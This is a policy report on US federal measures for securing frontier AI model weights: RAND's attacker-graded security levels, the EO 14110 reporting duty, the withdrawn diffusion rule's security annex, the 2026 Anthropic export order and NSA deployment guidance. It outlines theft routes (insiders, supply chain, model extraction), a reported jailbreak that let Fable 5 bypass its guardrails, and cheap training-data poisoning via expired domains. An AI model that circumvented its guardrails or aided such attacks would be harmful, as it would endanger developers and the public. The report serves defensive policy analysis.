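# US federal efforts to define security requirements for frontier AI developers

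## Model weights, attackers and what a graded requirement would look like

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. What a model learns in training is stored in a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's involvement. Since 2023 the US government has responded to the risk of theft with guidance, executive orders, export rules and legislation. These measures differ in whom they bind and in how precisely they describe the protection a developer must provide. Comparing them requires understanding what a thief gains, how a thief could get in, how protection could be graded, and which parts of the government have the power to give orders to private companies.

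### What a copied file gives away

During training, computers run huge amounts of text and other data through a model, changing its weights a little each time, until the model predicts the data well. This is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a widely cited report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for the research organization RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

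Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and doesn't need the data, the training computing power or the researchers' improvements to the training method. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which might be worked out from the weights themselves. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

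*AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of the limits on a model's behavior are in its weights, so an adversary who steals the weights could remove those limits and distribute an unrestricted version. It also warns that a rival country could erase years of technological lead through such a theft. Nobody can recall a leaked file. RAND counted one known case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press accounts of leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral.

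Developers also have source code, training data and trade secrets to protect, but RAND focuses on the weights, partly for practical reasons. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or block, and most staff can do their work without being able to read the whole file. Protecting the weights still leaves a good deal exposed, because an engineer can memorize the architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the know-how behind the models and identifies 44 routes by which it could leak, some as simple as a conversation.

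### Routes to theft

RAND lists 38 routes of attack on model weights, in nine categories. It included a route if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

Fifteen of the 38 attack methods are ordinary digital intrusions: exploiting software flaws, stealing or guessing passwords, and breaking or bypassing access controls. These attacks need not be sophisticated. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

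Five routes rely on people. An attacker can bribe an employee, extort one, place a candidate in a job, put pressure on the organization as a whole, or use access that the organization approved. RAND's experts disagreed about much, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Supply chain attacks come through the equipment and services a developer buys, the outside code it builds on, or a vendor that holds its information. Physical attacks range from a planted device (a $180 cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer) to an armed break-in or a military takeover. The remaining routes include eavesdropping, reading signals that leak from hardware, and methods specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers to many queries.

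Strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. If a developer secures its main servers well but a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere, a thief can steal that copy.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

Defending against a foreign intelligence service costs more than defending against a hobbyist. So RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker a system must withstand at each level.

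The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each attack route is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target is an average technology company with only basic protections. They then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route it blocks. They adjusted the resulting lists over several rounds of consultation, so the lists depend more on expert judgment than on a formula.

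| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of one operation | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals seizing an opportunity (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
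| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with real access | Software interfaces that make copying harder; an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that protect the weights while in use |
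| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | Weights on a completely isolated network; hardware only from extremely reliable sources |

The attackers' budgets rise a millionfold from the lowest class to the highest. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and each security level includes every measure of the levels below. RAND grouped criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers together at SL3, although they have little in common, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. A system at SL2 is not protected against insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

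RAND's overview lists contain roughly 160 measures by a simple count: 26 at SL1, about 40 each at SL2, SL3 and SL4, and 17 at SL5. SL5 has the shortest list even though RAND considered it out of reach in 2024, so the number of measures is a poor indicator of how hard a level is to attain. For the near term, RAND identified eight urgent priorities, including gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It thought most of these were feasible within about a year and found that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them.

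### What a developer must show to claim a level

Each security level is defined by the attacks a developer's system could thwart. At SL3, the system "can likely thwart" syndicates and insiders. The wording is weaker at SL5, where the system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The measures listed for each level are RAND's estimate of the minimum such a system would include. RAND calls them benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

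To claim SL3, a developer must therefore do more than complete the list. It must cover every place where the weights are used, including training, research, the public service and any copies that customers run on their own premises. It must also produce evidence that the attacker would fail, and the benchmarks help with this. SL3 includes simulated attacks by an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and instructions to test insiders. SL4 adds attempts to smuggle the weights out and testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

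Nobody certifies that a developer meets RAND's security levels, and developers have taken advantage of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which describes each of its security levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's. The developer explains in a footnote that the levels align with RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. That is a defensible reading, since RAND did define its levels by their goals, but it makes the claim very hard for an outsider to check. Other companies have promised less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public security commitment.

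The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A government that wrote SL3 into a rule would have something close to a professional consensus behind it, but for SL5 it would have to choose between conflicting expert views. Others have since started working out what SL5 should require, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites both RAND's report and the federal catalogue of security controls.

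### Grading by attacker, by harm, or not at all

Suppose a developer has a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The main copy of the weights is on well-guarded servers, but a research team keeps another copy on a machine that many employees can access.

Under an ungraded checklist, a developer passes if it encrypts the weights, requires multifactor login and logs access. A developer with a harmless model would face the same requirements.

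A rule graded by harm sets security requirements according to the consequences of a loss. If theft of a model could be catastrophic, the model goes into the top tier and its developer must apply a longer and stricter list of controls. Federal information security already works similarly, with NIST's baseline controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Grading by harm is an improvement because the requirements increase with the potential damage. But the rule doesn't specify which attackers the controls must stop, so a developer can comply by applying a list that would stop a criminal gang but may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service.

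Under a rule graded by attacker, the developer must show that a specified adversary would probably fail to steal the weights. At SL3, for example, the adversary could be ten professionals with $1 million and several months, or a disgruntled employee. However many controls the developer has installed, it cannot show that the employee would probably fail, because the employee can take the research team's copy of the weights.

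RAND's lists include several federal standards. SL3 calls for NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and SL4 calls for the "High" tier of FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use. Each is only one of about 40 entries, so a developer that met FedRAMP High could still be a long way from SL4.

RAND's scale describes what a developer needs to stop a given attacker, but RAND says the levels do not determine which model needs which level. A full graded requirement would therefore also need a rule for assigning levels to models, most naturally based on the damage a stolen model could do. Its weak point would be verification, because an inspector can check whether a control exists, but whether the controls would stop a spy agency is a matter of expert opinion.

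### The forms a federal requirement can take

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons why companies left to themselves will protect their weights less than the public interest requires. A developer bears only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, and it falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not. He cites a version of Google DeepMind's safety framework in which the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. If he is right, the legal form of a federal measure matters at least as much as its technical content.

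The mildest form is voluntary agency guidance, which developers may ignore. A contract condition is enforceable, but only against companies that want to sell to the government. A reporting duty obliges a company to tell the government what it has or does, perhaps including how it guards its weights, but does not oblige it to guard them better. An export license governs the transfer of controlled technology abroad, so the licensing requirement can stop a sale but does not prevent theft. A statute can cover every developer above a threshold, whether or not it sells to the government, and can set up an inspector and penalties.

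Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven existing US security regimes, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched how similar ones might work for AI. They expect a statute to provide the most security but also burden industry most. Their version sorts models into tiers by risk and sets goals for protection against nation-states. Their contract-based version has High, Medium and Low tiers that depend on the sensitivity of the data and the impact of the use. They rate it in the middle on security, because overly strict requirements would drive developers away from federal business, and rate self-regulation last. These ratings are judgments drawn from other industries, since no such regime for AI developers existed to observe, but the ordering seems hard to dispute.

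Four agencies matter most, and their powers over a private developer are narrower than their names suggest:

- NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, writes standards that federal agencies must often follow, but it does not regulate companies, which use its guidance by choice unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot on its own authority demand a model or order a security fix.
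- The National Security Agency (NSA) can issue binding directions for the government's classified and military systems, while to a developer's commercial systems it can only offer advice.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, can require a license for controlled exports, attach conditions to it and compel companies to answer industry surveys, but its licensing power does not dictate how a developer guards a file that neither leaves the country nor reaches a foreign national.

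### Four questions for every measure

With these distinctions in hand, one can put the same four questions to any federal measure on AI security.

1. Does it reach a developer's own weights? Many security rules protect the government's data, or the AI systems that agencies use, and leave the file on the developer's servers alone.
2. Whom does it bind? The answer may be every frontier developer, only contractors or exporters, only federal agencies, or nobody.
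3. Does it set several levels of protection? Two or more tiers count only if some rule says which tier a given model needs.
4. Does an attacker define each level? Mentioning foreign spies in a preamble is not enough. The text has to name the kind of adversary that a system at that level must withstand, as RAND does when it ties SL3 to syndicates and insiders.

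## The 2023 reporting duty and export controls on model weights

Since 2023 the Commerce Department has used compulsory powers over frontier developers in three ways. It required them to answer questions about how they protect their models, wrote export rules for the weights of closed models, and in June 2026 ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Only the export rules are known to have contained a security standard for weights, and the department withdrew them before anyone had to meet the standard.

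### What developers had to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of the order concerned other matters, from workers' rights to the government's own use of AI, and one section commissioned documents from NIST on secure development. The duty to report how weights are protected takes up a single clause. In the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), section 4.2 directs the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they are developing or intend to develop. The reports had to cover:

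- training that the company was doing or planning, including the physical and digital protections that guard the training process against tampering;
- who owns and who holds the model's weights, and which physical and cybersecurity measures protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behavior in a model, along with the company's own safety measures.

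The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. This is the right test for theft, since a thief can remove the safeguards.

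The definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report those that reached a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a training run would pass the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

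The order covered a developer's own weights and applied to every developer above its threshold, whether or not the company sold anything to the government. But it set only one threshold, and the same duty applied to every model above it. Its closest description of an attacker was the phrase "sophisticated threats", which it used about tampering with the training process, not theft of the weights.

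### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export office, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, just before the order's 90-day deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made this one-time survey a regular requirement.

Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have to notify the Bureau by email at the next quarterly date. The Bureau would then send detailed questions, which had to cover who held the weights and how the company protected them. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything the Bureau still found unclear. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm each quarter,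 for seven quarters in a row, that it had nothing to report.

The rule covered US citizens, permanent residents and companies, the companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that responding would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models, and the Bureau noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the computing threshold.

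### Why a duty to report is not a duty to protect

Under the proposed rule, the developer in the earlier example would have to tell the Bureau, accurately and on time, how it protects both copies of its weights when asked. It could still leave the research team's poorly guarded copy where it is, because the proposal contained no minimum security standard and no procedure for ordering repairs.

When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information vital for ensuring that the technology can withstand cyberattacks, which overstated what the rule could do. According to the more careful explanation published with the proposal, officials would use the answers to decide which models were secure enough for products essential to national defense, and to assess whether further government action was needed. Any such action would have needed its own legal basis.

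The choice of law largely explains this. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. The powers the Bureau invoked under it allow the government to demand information, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of industry's capabilities. These powers are well suited to finding out how a company stores its model weights, but poorly suited to requiring it to store them differently.

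A reporting duty is still useful. If several developers described the same weakness, the government would know about it, and officials who later wanted to write a standard would have a record of what developers already did. A company that has to describe its protections in writing may also notice a gap. But the Bureau had to keep the answers confidential, so customers, investors and journalists could not use them to press a careless developer. Confidentiality was reasonable, since a published list of weak points would help thieves, but it meant that only the government could read the answers, and the government could not order changes.

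President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two months earlier, the AGORA database still listed the Bureau's rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as an unfinished proposal. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act or the older executive order that gives the Act's information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department. A later administration could probably send developers another survey without asking Congress.

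### A license for sending weights abroad

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a second measure under export law, which lets Commerce prohibit activities as well as collect information about them. The measure, usually called the AI diffusion rule, mostly limited how many advanced chips other countries could buy, but it also created the first export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this control in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), citing intelligence assessments that advanced models could support military applications and offensive cyber operations and could make weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to develop.

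The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a license to send controlled weights to any country. The Bureau would by default refuse an application if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. A foreign company also needed a license to transfer the weights of a sufficiently advanced closed model that it had trained abroad on controlled US chips.

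The rule covered only closed models, and its threshold could move. It excluded any model trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best openly published model, so some closed models could become exempt each time someone released a stronger open one. This makes sense as export policy, because there is little point in restricting capabilities that a foreign government can already get by downloading an open model. Oddly, a developer that needed permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil could still lawfully publish them for everyone, because the security conditions expressly did not prevent deliberate publication.

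Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Applying this strictly to weights would have forced American developers to seek licenses for many of their own researchers. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the 19 listed places.

### The security conditions

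Companies that wanted to store controlled weights abroad without an individual license had to meet security conditions, as did data center operators that wanted standing approval to receive large numbers of advanced chips. A standing permission, called a license exception, let companies from listed countries store weights anywhere except Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, if the storage site was secure enough. Both groups had to follow the same three paragraphs of an annex, which contain the most detailed security rules for model weights in any of the three measures.

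The first paragraph set a general baseline. A data center had to meet the controls in NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, at the level of FedRAMP High, plus nine further controls that the rule listed by number. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The data center also had to have no windows in its core server areas, meet parts of a Defense Department building standard, and have either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

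The second paragraph dealt with AI in particular. Operators had to comply with all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet from the NSA that was otherwise only advice. They also had to follow three rules written for the weights themselves:

- The weights had to sit on dedicated devices that no other organization used.
- The operator had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, work out how much data it needed to let out to do its job, and cap it at that rate.
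- If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, thoroughly reviewed one, for example one that only let users query the model.

If the weights fill two terabytes, the third rule would require the narrow design for any interface that lets out more than about 127 kilobytes a second, the rate at which the whole file would leak in six months. An ordinary gigabit office connection could copy the same file in about four and a half hours. The rule makes sensible use of the weights' size, which RAND had also pointed to as an advantage for the defender.

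The third paragraph required an operator to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data center and rule out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. Anyone who had worked for a private company from those countries needed additional vetting. The operator also had to run a program to detect insider threats.

### Tiers by country

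The rule had tiers, but they depended on where the recipient had its headquarters.

| Recipient's headquarters | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights | Security conditions for an approved data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 listed partners | License applications presumed approved | No individual license needed if the storage site met the conditions and was outside Macau and the embargoed countries | One fixed set |
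| Most other countries | Presumed approved up to a national cap, then refused | License needed, presumed refused | The same set, possibly with additions that depended on the location |
| China, Macau and other embargoed places | Presumed refused | License needed, presumed refused | Not eligible |

The rule's security conditions would have required the same protection for a model just over the threshold as for one that could help design a pathogen. The rule used a federal standard, FIPS 199, that rates information as low, moderate or high according to the harm its loss would cause. This scale could have supported stricter requirements for more dangerous models, but the rule assigned all controlled weights the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

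The standard required an operator to consider an adversary's "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity" in its security planning, but the operator could choose which adversary to plan against and did not have to show that the adversary would fail. The rules on personnel and ownership were clearly aimed at China, yet a data center could pass every check without anyone testing whether Chinese intelligence could get in. The yearly outside attestation covered only the NIST controls. For the rules written specifically for weights, the Bureau relied on the operator's certification and its own right to audit.

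The conditions look fairly demanding by RAND's standards. Rate limits, dedicated devices, an insider threat program and FedRAMP High all resemble measures that RAND lists at SL3 or SL4. But the rule left out much of the rest of the SL4 list, so saying that it put SL4 into law would overstate what it required.

A bigger weakness was that the conditions did not apply to weights a developer kept on its own servers in California, because keeping them there was not an export. To keep a copy in rented space in a Singapore data center under the license exception, the same developer needed dedicated devices, rate limits and vetted staff for that copy. A spy agency would target whichever copy was easier to steal, and after the rule that might well have been the one in California. Some developers would perhaps have applied the same controls everywhere for simplicity, but the rule did not require it.

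None of these requirements took effect for model weights. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 15, 2026 to comply with its three security paragraphs. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, so no data center had to meet the security conditions. There is no record of what they would have cost or whether they would have stopped anyone.

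### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

The next export control on frontier models came a year later, as an order to a single company, Anthropic. It covered Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same technology with extra guardrails for public use. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order required Anthropic to suspend all use of the two models by foreign nationals, including those on its staff. Anthropic disabled both models on June 12, according to Gokkoyun (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. American customers also lost access, presumably because an online service cannot easily verify every user's nationality.

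The government cited national security, saying that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's guardrails that would let the public model do what Mythos could do. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that similar workarounds existed for other publicly available models. If so, the order singled out one developer for a weakness its competitors shared. Neither side has made its evidence public in enough detail to show whether Anthropic is right.

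A jailbreak is a different problem from theft. Someone who tricks Fable into helping with a cyberattack doesn't obtain the weights. The model still runs on a computer Anthropic controls, so Anthropic can block the user or change the guardrails. It can do neither once someone has stolen the weights. The order addressed jailbreaks by restricting who could use the models. Neither Gold nor Gokkoyun describes any requirement about where Anthropic had to store the weights, how it had to guard them, or what kind of attacker it had to keep out.

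Barring foreign employees from the models may have slightly reduced the risk of theft, since fewer people would have been in a position to leak something. But American employees can also be bribed, and the bar would not have stopped outside hackers. The diffusion rule had taken the opposite approach to both employees and customers. It exempted permanent employees from the license requirement. It restricted the weights file but expressly allowed approved data centers to let customers query advanced models.

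In the last full week of June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations that the government had approved. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His wording contrasts with the executive order the president had signed on June 2, which relied on voluntary testing and, as quoted in NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing". Even without licensing authority from that order, the government could use export law to stop a release.

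Lifting the controls came with conditions. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, an article on a minor news site, Lutnick's letter recorded commitments by Anthropic to do more to find and fix security risks, work with the government on security protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity involving its models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. A source told the outlet that Anthropic had also added a safeguard to block the jailbreak techniques.

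Only those protocols might have included a duty to protect the weights. It is unclear from the reported terms whether "security" meant preventing jailbreaks, preventing theft of the weights, or both. The terms include no security levels or named standard, so another developer could not learn from them what it would have to do to avoid Anthropic's experience. OpenAI already faced similar uncertainty that month. The White House had asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, and the company complied but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

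## Joint guidance from the NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA's AI Security Center published an information sheet in April 2024 as voluntary advice. The diffusion rule would have made it binding on some data centers. The sheet contains specific recommendations for protecting model weights, but it is for organizations that run models someone else has built.

### The center and its purpose

General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's outgoing director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA AI Security Center* (2023) attributed the decision to an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. The center took over the agency's existing work on AI security, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. The Record reported that it would be part of the Cybersecurity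 Collaboration Center, through which the NSA works with private companies, and would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property.

Nakasone said the center would draw on foreign intelligence when it developed best practices and ways of assessing risk. This is its main advantage over NIST, because the NSA spies on foreign governments and so should know more about how their hackers work and what it would take to keep them out of a developer's network.

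He wanted the center to promote secure AI within national security systems (the government's classified and military systems) and the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the military). Any frontier developer can read the center's public guidance, but only those that do defense work are part of this core audience.

The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* links the new wording to a recent executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center's position within the NSA may also change. Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* described plans for a large reorganization starting in October 2026 that would include a new organization for AI. It was unclear whether the new organizations would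 replace existing divisions.

### Who the 2024 guidance is for

The center released its first publication, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on April 15, 2024, 200 days after Nakasone's announcement. Six other agencies signed it: the FBI; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks; and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

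In the executive summary, the agencies address organizations that deploy and operate AI systems "designed and developed by another entity". CISA's short release notice, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), also refers to "externally developed" systems. In its press release, the NSA (2024) said the guidance was for defense companies and owners of national security systems. The advice best fits organizations that run a model on their own premises or in a private cloud. The agencies exclude those that only use a system run by someone else, such as a law firm with a chatbot subscription.

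The stated readership therefore excludes developers that offer their own models to the public. For design and development, the agencies refer readers to *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other partners released in November 2023 for both developers and operators. The 2024 sheet mostly treats the developer as a supplier. In it, the agencies advise operators to require a threat model from the developer, describing who might attack the system and how, and to consider security when writing the contract.

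The advice on protecting weights can achieve only so much because it is addressed to organizations that run someone else's model. Many of them have downloaded an open model, and a thief gains little from stealing a file that anyone can download. The advice matters more if the operator has retrained the model on sensitive data or holds a closed model's weights under license. Yet the agencies justify protecting weights by the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training, which are largely the developer's investment.

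### The advice on weights

The agencies recommend that operators "aggressively isolate" stored weights, for example in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network. An intruder who gets in through an employee's email would still have to break into a second, better-guarded area. Isolation does not stop people who already have access to that area, or protect copies left outside it. The agencies also suggest storing the weights in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. These devices are built for small secrets such as encryption keys, so they are impractical for a frontier model that takes up terabytes.

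Hardware security modules make more sense for storing the encryption keys than for storing the weights. Under the guidance, an operator encrypts the stored weights and keeps the keys in a module, which decrypts the file on demand. For archived releases, the agencies warn against keeping the keys and the encrypted model in the same place. A thief who steals a disk or copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the keys. But servers normally have to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and an intruder who controls the servers could read them there. An administrator who is allowed to request decryption could also obtain the weights. RAND's SL4 includes chips that protect weights while in use, but the 2024 sheet does not mention such chips.

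Encryption may also weaken with time. The NSA has since urged agencies with national security systems to upgrade to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The NSA and two other federal bodies added that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Later decryption is probably a modest worry for model weights, since a model stolen today could be obsolete by the time anyone can decrypt it.

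The agencies also advise operators to disable hardware communication features they don't need and to protect against signals that leak from equipment. These measures could stop a thief from sending data out through a forgotten wireless function, or from learning something about the weights by measuring a device's emissions. They would not help if the manufacturer had shipped a compromised device. The agencies qualify this advice with "as feasible", so each operator can decide how much of it to follow.

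The agencies aim to make it harder to copy the weights through the interfaces that software uses to reach them. Their example is an interface that returns only the data needed for the task, to hinder "model inversion". The example is a little odd because *AI Data Security*, a later sheet from the center and its partners (2025), defines model inversion as working out details of the training data from a model's answers, which is not the same as stealing its weights. Returning less data should still make it harder to reconstruct the model. But the earlier guidance does not limit how fast data can leave, as the diffusion rule does, so an attacker who gets past the interface could copy the whole file at full network speed.

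Limits on privileged access are the strongest part of the advice on insider threats. The agencies recommend that only privileged users be able to reach the weights, under two-person control so that nobody can act alone. Administrators should use multifactor login and dedicated, specially secured computers. With these measures, one bribed employee or stolen password should not be enough to get the weights. Two employees working together could still get them, and the agencies do not say how small the privileged group should be or whether the operator should vet its members.

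The agencies advise recording the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts for suspicious activity. They also recommend software that looks for unusual user behavior, which may reveal an insider, and backups of the logs that nobody can alter. Logging does not prevent theft, but it helps an operator notice one and would help investigators find out what an intruder took. Protecting the weights then depends on how quickly someone responds, and the agencies suggest a way to block suspicious users immediately or cut all incoming connections in a major incident.

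### Unnamed attackers and a single level

The 2024 sheet describes attackers as "malicious cyber actors", some of them "advanced". The agencies note that an attack's sophistication and methods depend on the adversary, and they leave each organization to consider its own "threat profile". A defense contractor might consider Chinese intelligence and a hospital might consider a ransomware gang, and both would be following the guidance.

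The agencies also do not reserve any measures for higher-risk models. They describe the advice as especially relevant to "high-threat, high-value environments", but recommend the same measures to everyone. They aligned the advice with the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of protections that CISA and NIST recommend to all organizations against the most common and damaging threats. Those protections are a sensible starting point for a bank or a shipyard, but less common threats are a greater concern for the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon.

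The sheet recommends audits and simulated attacks by outside experts, but it does not specify how skilled the testers should be, how long they should have or what they should try to steal. An operator could hire a small firm for a week, pass the test and learn very little about whether a nation-state could break in.

### What a developer could use on a training cluster

Suppose the developer from the earlier example is training its next model on a cluster of several thousand chips. The training software saves a copy of the weights every hour, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Over a three-month run this produces about 2,200 copies. A few hundred researchers can start jobs on the cluster.

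Following the guidance, the developer could encrypt every saved copy, keep the keys in hardware modules and move the copies into an isolated part of the network. It could also require two people to approve any transfer out, give administrators dedicated computers and allow connections only to approved destinations. The agencies' most useful recommendation might be to irretrievably delete models and keys once a process that exposed them is finished. Applied strictly, this would remove most of the 2,200 copies, along with the research team's poorly guarded copy from the earlier example.

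Other parts of the guidance are poorly suited to developers that train their own models. Two people can approve the export of a finished model but not every operation in a training run, because the software constantly reads and rewrites the weights. The developer would have to work out for itself which operations need a second person. It would also have to let researchers run experiments without being able to read the whole weights file, a problem that hardly arises for an organization that only runs a finished model. The advice to inspect an imported model in a secure area before using it has little relevance to a company training its own from scratch.

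The guidance does not define how much security is enough. If a developer's security chief asked for $50 million to isolate the cluster completely, the company could not use the guidance to judge whether its model warranted the expense. RAND's scheme would at least let it ask which attackers the isolation would keep out.

### Later publications

Most of the center's later work is for organizations that use AI. In May 2025, it published guidance on data security with CISA, the FBI and agencies from three allied countries. The guidance mainly concerns tampering, such as inserting false or malicious material into training data, which can change how a model behaves. The agencies mention securing training pipelines to prevent tampering with a model's parameters (its weights), but they do not discuss keeping the weights secret.

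That document is nevertheless more precise than its predecessor in two ways. First, it estimates that an attacker could poison enough of a public dataset for an attack to work for roughly $1,000, and in some cases $60, by buying expired web addresses that the dataset still links to. The agencies conclude that even attackers with few resources are a viable threat. Second, it advises organizations to sort data by sensitivity and protect each category accordingly. The center has therefore shown that it can describe an attacker's budget and recommend graded protection, but only for data, not for model weights.

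In the data guidance, the agencies also want developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, to make every effort to filter out malicious data and, ideally, to provide evidence that the filtering works. They advise customers to strongly consider requiring a formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. A large customer could enforce this through a contract. The agencies suggest nothing similar for model weights, perhaps because a poisoned model harms customers directly, while they may never notice that someone has stolen a copy.

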